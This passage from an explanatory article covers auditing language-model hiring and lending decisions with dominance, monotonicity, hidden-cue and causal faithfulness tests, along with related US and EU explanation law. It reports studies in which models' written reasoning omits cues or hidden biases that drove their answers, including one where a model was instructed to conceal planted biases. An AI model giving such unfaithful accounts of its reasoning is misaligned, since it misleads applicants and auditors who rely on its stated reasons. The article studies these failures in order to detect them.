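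Some models do have consistent hidden preferences. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, among the significant effects models left unmentioned, every gender effect favoured women and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minority applicants. They caution that flaws in their edits may have affected the apparent direction. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's loan decisions can consistently follow a rule that never appears in its written reasoning.

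### What other tests can detect

Other tests of faithfulness find some of the faults that dominance and monotonicity tests miss, and the reverse is also true.

| Test | Can it find a factor that the rationale omits? | Can it find a strength that counted as a weakness? | Does it identify the factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cue | Only the planted cue | No | Yes |
| Causal measure | Yes, if the factor is on the list | No | Yes |
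| Contradictory answers | It shows that something is wrong | No | No |
| Removing uncredited facts | Yes | No | Only if someone tests the facts one at a time |
| Dominance | Only if the factor outweighs the stronger applicant's lead | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

In a hidden-cue test, researchers add something to the input that pushes the model towards an answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by suggesting an answer to the model, or by making "A" the right answer to every worked example. Newer models still sometimes leave such cues out of their explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it had influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9%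 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on how acknowledgements were counted, since one model scored 81.0% by the main method and 71.9% by another.

The location of a cue also affects how often a model's written reasoning acknowledges its influence. Gema and colleagues gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had supposedly fetched. They then checked whether the written reasoning recorded a decision to follow the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. For every model, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the evidence was in the fetched document, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Screening software may fetch applications in a similar way, so an auditor who plants a cue should put it where applicants' details normally appear.

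A hidden-cue test uses a known influence, so it can show directly that an explanation omits that influence. But it can detect only influences the tester thought to plant, and Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation can omit a cue and still be partly faithful. They took explanations that hadn't mentioned a cue and made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one small model, in at least half of the explanations they could test this way, unlearning at least one step changed the answer.

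Matton and colleagues' causal measure tests each fact in the question, so it doesn't need a planted cue. They used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams, and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. On the stereotype questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match between what the explanations cited and what affected the answers. The margins of error were wide, and GPT-4o's ran from 0.24 to 0.86. On the medical questions, the models' scores were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively.

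One of those medical questions described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. The measure can therefore show both kinds of fault in a rationale and which facts are involved, which a dominance violation can't do.

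However, the measure records only how much the answers shift when a fact changes, not the direction of the shift. Suppose a better degree cut Ben's chance of acceptance from 60% to 40%, and every rationale called the degree "a clear strength". Because the degree would affect the answers strongly and be mentioned often, it would raise the model's faithfulness score, whereas a monotonicity test would detect the drop in his chance of acceptance.

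*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses the method most similar to a dominance test, comparing a model's answers to opposite questions. It put 4,834 pairs of questions to models current in early 2025 and collected ten responses to each question. It counts a pair as unfaithful when the answers don't fit any single stable rule, even if each argument makes sense alone. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually denied both that a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and that the salt flat lies south of the river. It compared hemispheres to answer the first question, but dismissed "south of" as meaningless between continents when answering the second.

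The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Removing ambiguous questions had lowered the rates, which ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the study. Disputed pairs of applicants could inflate a violation rate as the ambiguous questions did.

The study also had to consider an explanation similar to misreading, that a reworded question might lead a model to recall different facts. Among the eight models with the most unfaithful pairs, in a median of 52% of those pairs the model changed the facts but not the argument, so faulty recall might explain them. In a median of 18%, the model changed only the argument, which faulty recall can't explain. An auditor who makes the model grade applicants first is looking for the same distinction, with the advantage that the facts are in the file.

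The researchers note that contradictions are harder to detect in matters of judgment, where several arguments may be valid. Dominated pairs avoid this difficulty because no weighting of the agreed criteria favours the weaker applicant.

The best of these methods for biases like the one against northerners is Arcuschin and colleagues' search for unmentioned influences, in which a language model proposes the facts to test. They checked the method by planting 80 biases in Gemma 3 27B's instructions and ordering the model to keep half of them out of its reasoning. The search caught 85% of the 40 secret biases and correctly ignored all 40 that the model stated openly. It can't find a bias that the proposing model misses, whereas a dominance test requires no guess about the hidden factor, only a pair of applicants whose verdicts that factor has reversed.

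## What can a rejected applicant or an auditor do with a violation?

The usefulness of a violation depends on who can find it. Ben has his own file and rejection letter, but he can't see Ana's ratings. He would learn that he dominates her only if she showed him her application or somebody with access to both files compared them.

| Who | What they usually have | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
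| Rejected applicant | Own file, verdict and rationale | Whether the rationale gets the file right |
| Court, or lawyers in a lawsuit | Both files and both rationales, perhaps the ratings | Dominance between named applicants |
| Auditor with access to the model | The whole pool and the model | Dominance, monotonicity, noise and order effects |

A rejected applicant can sometimes run a crude monotonicity test by applying again without an optional qualification. This is safer than inventing a better degree, which would be dishonest and, in a loan application, could be fraud. If the weaker application succeeds, that is some evidence of a violation, though chance could explain a difference between two single runs.

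Ben could also ask the employer whether, in this round, the system accepted anyone it rated no higher than him on any of the stated criteria. The employer could answer yes or no without showing him anyone else's file. Outside a lawsuit it could probably also refuse, so whether he gets an answer may depend on the legal rules on evidence and explanations.

### Superior qualifications in US employment law

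US law generally lets a private employer reject the better applicant, as long as the reason isn't race, sex or another protected characteristic. In a typical lawsuit, the applicant first shows that they were qualified and were rejected in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the applicant tries to prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false one that hides discrimination.

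In *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), two Black superintendents at a poultry plant sued after the company promoted two white candidates to shift manager. The appeals court had held that better qualifications prove pretext only if the difference would virtually "jump off the page and slap you in the face". The Supreme Court rejected this wording as unhelpful and imprecise. It confirmed that superior qualifications can be evidence of pretext, but it didn't choose a test of its own. Instead, it mentioned several that lower courts had used:

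- the rejected applicant's qualifications were clearly superior
- a reasonable employer would have found the rejected applicant significantly better qualified
- no reasonable person could have chosen the other candidate

Ben might fail all of these, since he leads Ana by only one grade on one criterion. Hugo, who has a 5 for both his work sample and his experience, would do better against Gita, who has a 4 and a 1. The courts consider how large the gap is, but a candidate can dominate another by a small gap, as long as the other isn't ahead on any criterion. A violation still helps the rejected applicant, because the employer can't give the usual reply that the successful candidate was stronger in other ways.

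Ben also needs evidence of discrimination. As a man who lost to a woman, he could claim sex discrimination, and since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) he would face the same standard of proof as a woman. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a jury may infer discrimination if he proves that the stated reason was false, but it doesn't have to.

Pretext can be harder to prove when a language model supplies the reason for a rejection. Many US courts accept that an employer who honestly believed a mistaken reason was not lying, so an employer could say that it trusted the model's rationale and did not know it was false. That defence becomes much weaker if the employer keeps sending the same kind of letter after an auditor has reported the violations.

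### Reasons for refusing credit

A violation is more useful under US credit law, which regulates the reasons themselves. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason.

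This largely settles the dispute over whether a short rationale is meant to be complete. A lender may omit minor factors but not the one that decided the case. Suppose it rejects an applicant who earns $48,000, citing "insufficient income", and approves another who earns $40,000 and is no stronger in any other respect. If reruns rule out chance and the standard didn't change, insufficient income can't be the real reason for the rejection. The rejected applicant can complain about a false notice without proving discrimination. But again, only the lender, a regulator or a court can see both files.

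### The right to an explanation in the EU

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what a company must tell someone about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's German press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit as too poor.

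The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A plausible story written afterwards wouldn't meet that standard, so the ruling comes close to requiring a faithful rationale. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough either, because most people couldn't understand it.

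The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the result of a counterfactual edit, and it gives the applicant a claim to check. If a lender told someone that they would have got the loan with a lower income, it would be admitting a monotonicity violation. But the court didn't require this information in every case, and a lender that chooses which changes to report can leave out those that reveal violations.

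Even accurate advice can mislead a rejected applicant, because a change that would be enough to get the loan may stop working if the applicant goes further. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach an "explanation card" with the limits of their advice. In their example, a lender advises a rejected applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. On the card, the lender confirms that saving more would also work, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and warns that a new job might change the outcome.

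Dun & Bradstreet Austria had objected that its calculation method was a trade secret. It relied on an Austrian law that, as datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ Judgement on Credit Scoring* explains, generally denies access when disclosure would endanger such secrets. The court rejected this general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An authority could therefore see material that the applicant can't, although the ruling doesn't give Ben a right to have Ana's file compared with his.

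These rights apply to solely automated decisions. An earlier ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, extended them to cases where a lender relies heavily on an automatically generated score. They may not help Ben if a recruiter really reviewed his application before rejecting him.

### Has Article 86 of the AI Act been postponed?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may fill this gap. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The systems it covers include software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness or decides on admission to education, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to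 a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the article applies more broadly than the GDPR because it covers any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the result, even if a person makes the final decision. The employer or lender that uses the system has to give the explanation, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

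In July 2026, the EU postponed many duties for high-risk AI. The amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments don't mention it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026.

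An employer still has two arguments against this reading. The first is that no hiring system legally counts as "high-risk" until December 2027, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The second is that Article 111(2) exempts systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line.

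The postponement therefore doesn't change the date Article 86 starts to apply, but it leaves it unclear which systems the article covers. Until a court settles this, an applicant should also rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated. An auditor shouldn't describe Article 86 as suspended or as certainly enforceable against every hiring system.

### An error somewhere nearby

A good explanation might show Ben that the model contradicted itself, but not that it should have accepted him. Freiesleben and colleagues examine what evidence should make a decision maker reverse a decision. They judge each decision by the decision maker's own aims. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it sets a cutoff for the probability of repayment given the facts it collects.

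They distinguish four claims, from strongest to weakest:

- **Normative contestability:** the decision got this person wrong, for instance by refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid.
- **Epistemic contestability:** the decision was wrong given the bank's cutoff and the true values of the facts it collects about the person, which may differ from the values on record.
- **Somewhere contestability:** the model would make a wrong decision about someone with similar facts.
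- **Somewhere inaccuracy:** the model's estimated probability is wrong for someone similar, though every decision may be right.

LIME, a common explanation method, approximates a model's behaviour around one applicant with a weighted sum. This sum might give higher income a negative weight where monotonicity requires income to help. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the approximation is close enough, the model's estimate must then be wrong for somebody similar to the applicant, which is the weakest of the four claims.

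Their counterexample shows why a stronger claim doesn't follow. Each applicant has a single number, x, from 0 to 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. The model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. At x = 0.6 the estimate is 0.8, and it falls as x increases, when it should rise. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the model correctly accepts this applicant and decides correctly for everyone whose x is within 0.1 of theirs.

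A decision tree trained on data about 1,000 German loans rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks, but would have accepted the same person had they asked for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't improve an applicant's chances. But the refusal could still have been correct, if the tree's mistake was that it would grant the larger loan.

### Does this apply to two verdicts?

A dominance violation supports a stronger conclusion than an approximate trend in the model's estimates, because it compares two specific decisions. Suppose the model accepts Ana and rejects Ben, although Ben is at least as strong on every relevant fact in the files. Suppose also that better facts never lower the true probability of doing the job well. If accepting Ana was right, her probability was above the cutoff. Ben's is at least as high, so rejecting him was wrong. At least one of the two decisions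 is therefore mistaken, even if the applicants are not similar.

Freiesleben and colleagues' main point still holds, because the mistake may have been accepting Ana. Ben can use the violation to show that he met the employer's standard only if the employer maintains that Ana met it. If the employer admits that she fell short, it can uphold Ben's rejection but must explain why it hired her.

This argument needs dominance on the whole file, because an unmentioned fact could otherwise make both decisions right.

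A violation found by editing an application gives the applicant less leverage than one involving a real hire. Suppose the model rejects someone with four years' experience but accepts a copy of the same application that lists three. At least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but the employer never hired anyone based on the copy and can easily say that accepting it was the mistake.

The uncertainty matters less when the complaint is about the stated reasons, because a lender can refuse a loan correctly and still break Regulation B by giving a false reason.

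### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker to change a decision.

The most straightforward challenge is to an error in the recorded facts. If the system recorded Ben's degree grade as a 1, and he proves that it is a 4 and that the model accepts him with the right grade, the employer should reverse the decision. It could refuse only by doubting its own model. A dominance violation gives it grounds for that doubt, so Ben should also argue, in the alternative, that if the model is unreliable, the employer shouldn't rely on its rejection.

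An applicant can also produce evidence that the model didn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating might show dated drafts of her essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of it. Real models don't always use evidence that well, and the applicant will usually have to persuade a person that the new evidence matters.

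The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models, which the paper calls predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank could just as well have used any of 20 models, of which six accept an applicant and 14 reject them. Whichever decision is right, at least six models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. For a language model, 20 equally suitable versions of the instructions could take the place of the 20 models. Rerunning a single version 20 times would show only how much that version's decisions vary between runs.

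Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all this evidence, through the rights to contest an automated decision and to express a point of view. They would include limited access to try other inputs. Companies may object that this is expensive and could expose their methods. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without such support, and that a company unable to provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This is an interpretation of the law, which a company could dispute.

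### Accept the stronger, reject the weaker or decide again?

Once a violation is established, the employer can remove it by accepting Ben, rejecting Ana or reconsidering both.

If the lender stands by its approval of the weaker applicant, the natural remedy is to accept Ben too, which harms nobody if the lender has room for another loan. But if neither applicant met the standard, accepting Ben could be a mistake, because a loan he can't repay would hurt him as well as the lender.

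Rejecting Ana makes the verdicts consistent but doesn't help Ben. Ana did nothing wrong and may already have left another job. US courts are generally reluctant to remove an employee to make room for a victim of discrimination, and may instead order the employer to compensate the victim and offer them the next suitable vacancy. The US Equal Pay Act similarly forbids employers to fix unequal pay by lowering the higher wage.

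The two approaches can produce very different results across a pool of applicants. Of the six applicants used earlier to count violations, the model accepted Eva, Femi and Gita and rejected Hugo, Iris and Jon. If the employer accepts everyone who dominates an accepted applicant, Hugo and Iris are accepted too, which makes five of the six. If it instead rejects everyone whom a rejected applicant dominates, it rejects Eva, Femi and Gita because Hugo dominates all three, and no one is accepted.

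When it isn't clear which verdict was wrong, the best choice is to decide both cases again. The same model with the same instructions would probably repeat a systematic violation, so it is better to give both files, without names or verdicts, to two people who know the job and the published standard. The employer can promise beforehand to keep Ana whatever they decide, so that the review can change only Ben's result. If there was only one place and the reviewers prefer Ben, he should get the next vacancy or compensation.

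An auditor who finds many violations should ask the employer to change the system and reconsider the rejections it produced, as well as correct each pair, because applicants whom nobody compared went through the same faulty system.

### A rule that can't penalise a strength

The employer can prevent many violations by having the language model grade each criterion and ordinary code decide the verdict, using a fixed rule under which a better grade never lowers the result. For example, the code could add up the four grades and accept anyone with a total of at least 14. An applicant whose grades are at least as good as Ana's on every criterion then can't get a worse verdict than she does.

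Credit scorecards already make dominance and monotonicity easy to check. In an example scorecard by Poretschkin and Naeven, having no late payments adds 8 points, one subtracts 13, and two or more subtract 29. Income contributes between −4 and 5 points. Anyone reading the scorecard can see that the highest income can't make up for a single late payment, and that an additional late payment never raises the score.

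More complicated models can give the same guarantee. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, describes lenders that summarise a borrower's history in figures such as an average or a maximum, then feed these into a model with a fixed direction for each figure. If heavier use of credit can only raise the figures, and higher figures can only raise the risk score, then heavier use can never lower the score. Tan contrasts this with training that penalises violations, which makes them rarer but leaves some that are hard to find. Telling a language model to "be consistent" has the same weakness. Tan also notes that requiring the guarantee for every input is a choice about how scores ought to behave, not something regulators demand.

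The guarantee for the whole process depends on both the model's grading and the code's averaging. An average can't fall when one of its entries rises, but a language model may give a better work sample a lower grade. If the model misreads Ben's degree and grades it 1, the code rejects him for missing the pass mark while accepting Ana. That is a violation on the applicants' real qualifications, even though it isn't one on the model's grades.

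Suppose each grade independently has a 10% chance of being one point too low and a 10% chance of being one point too high. Ana would then pass and Ben fail about 3% of the time. Grading every criterion three times and taking the middle grade would reduce this to about 0.4% if the errors are independent. Regrading wouldn't help if the model misread Ben's degree the same way each time, or if it graded work samples from one part of the city more harshly.

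The fixed rule makes such errors easier to challenge. Ben's letter could list his four grades, his total of 12 and the pass mark, which fully explain the final step. He would see the 1 for his degree and could send in his certificate, without needing to know about Ana. The certificate would be evidence that a recorded fact was wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues consider such evidence sufficient for a reversal.

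The employer gives up some flexibility in return. If a thin portfolio should count for less from a senior applicant, the employer has to write that exception into the rule and accept that a better title will no longer always help an applicant. Recruiters who may overrule the result can reintroduce violations, so the employer should record each override with its reason. The fixed rule doesn't take the system outside the AI Act. Poretschkin and Naeven explain that the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, but they argue that the whole workflow counts, and here a language model supplies the grades.
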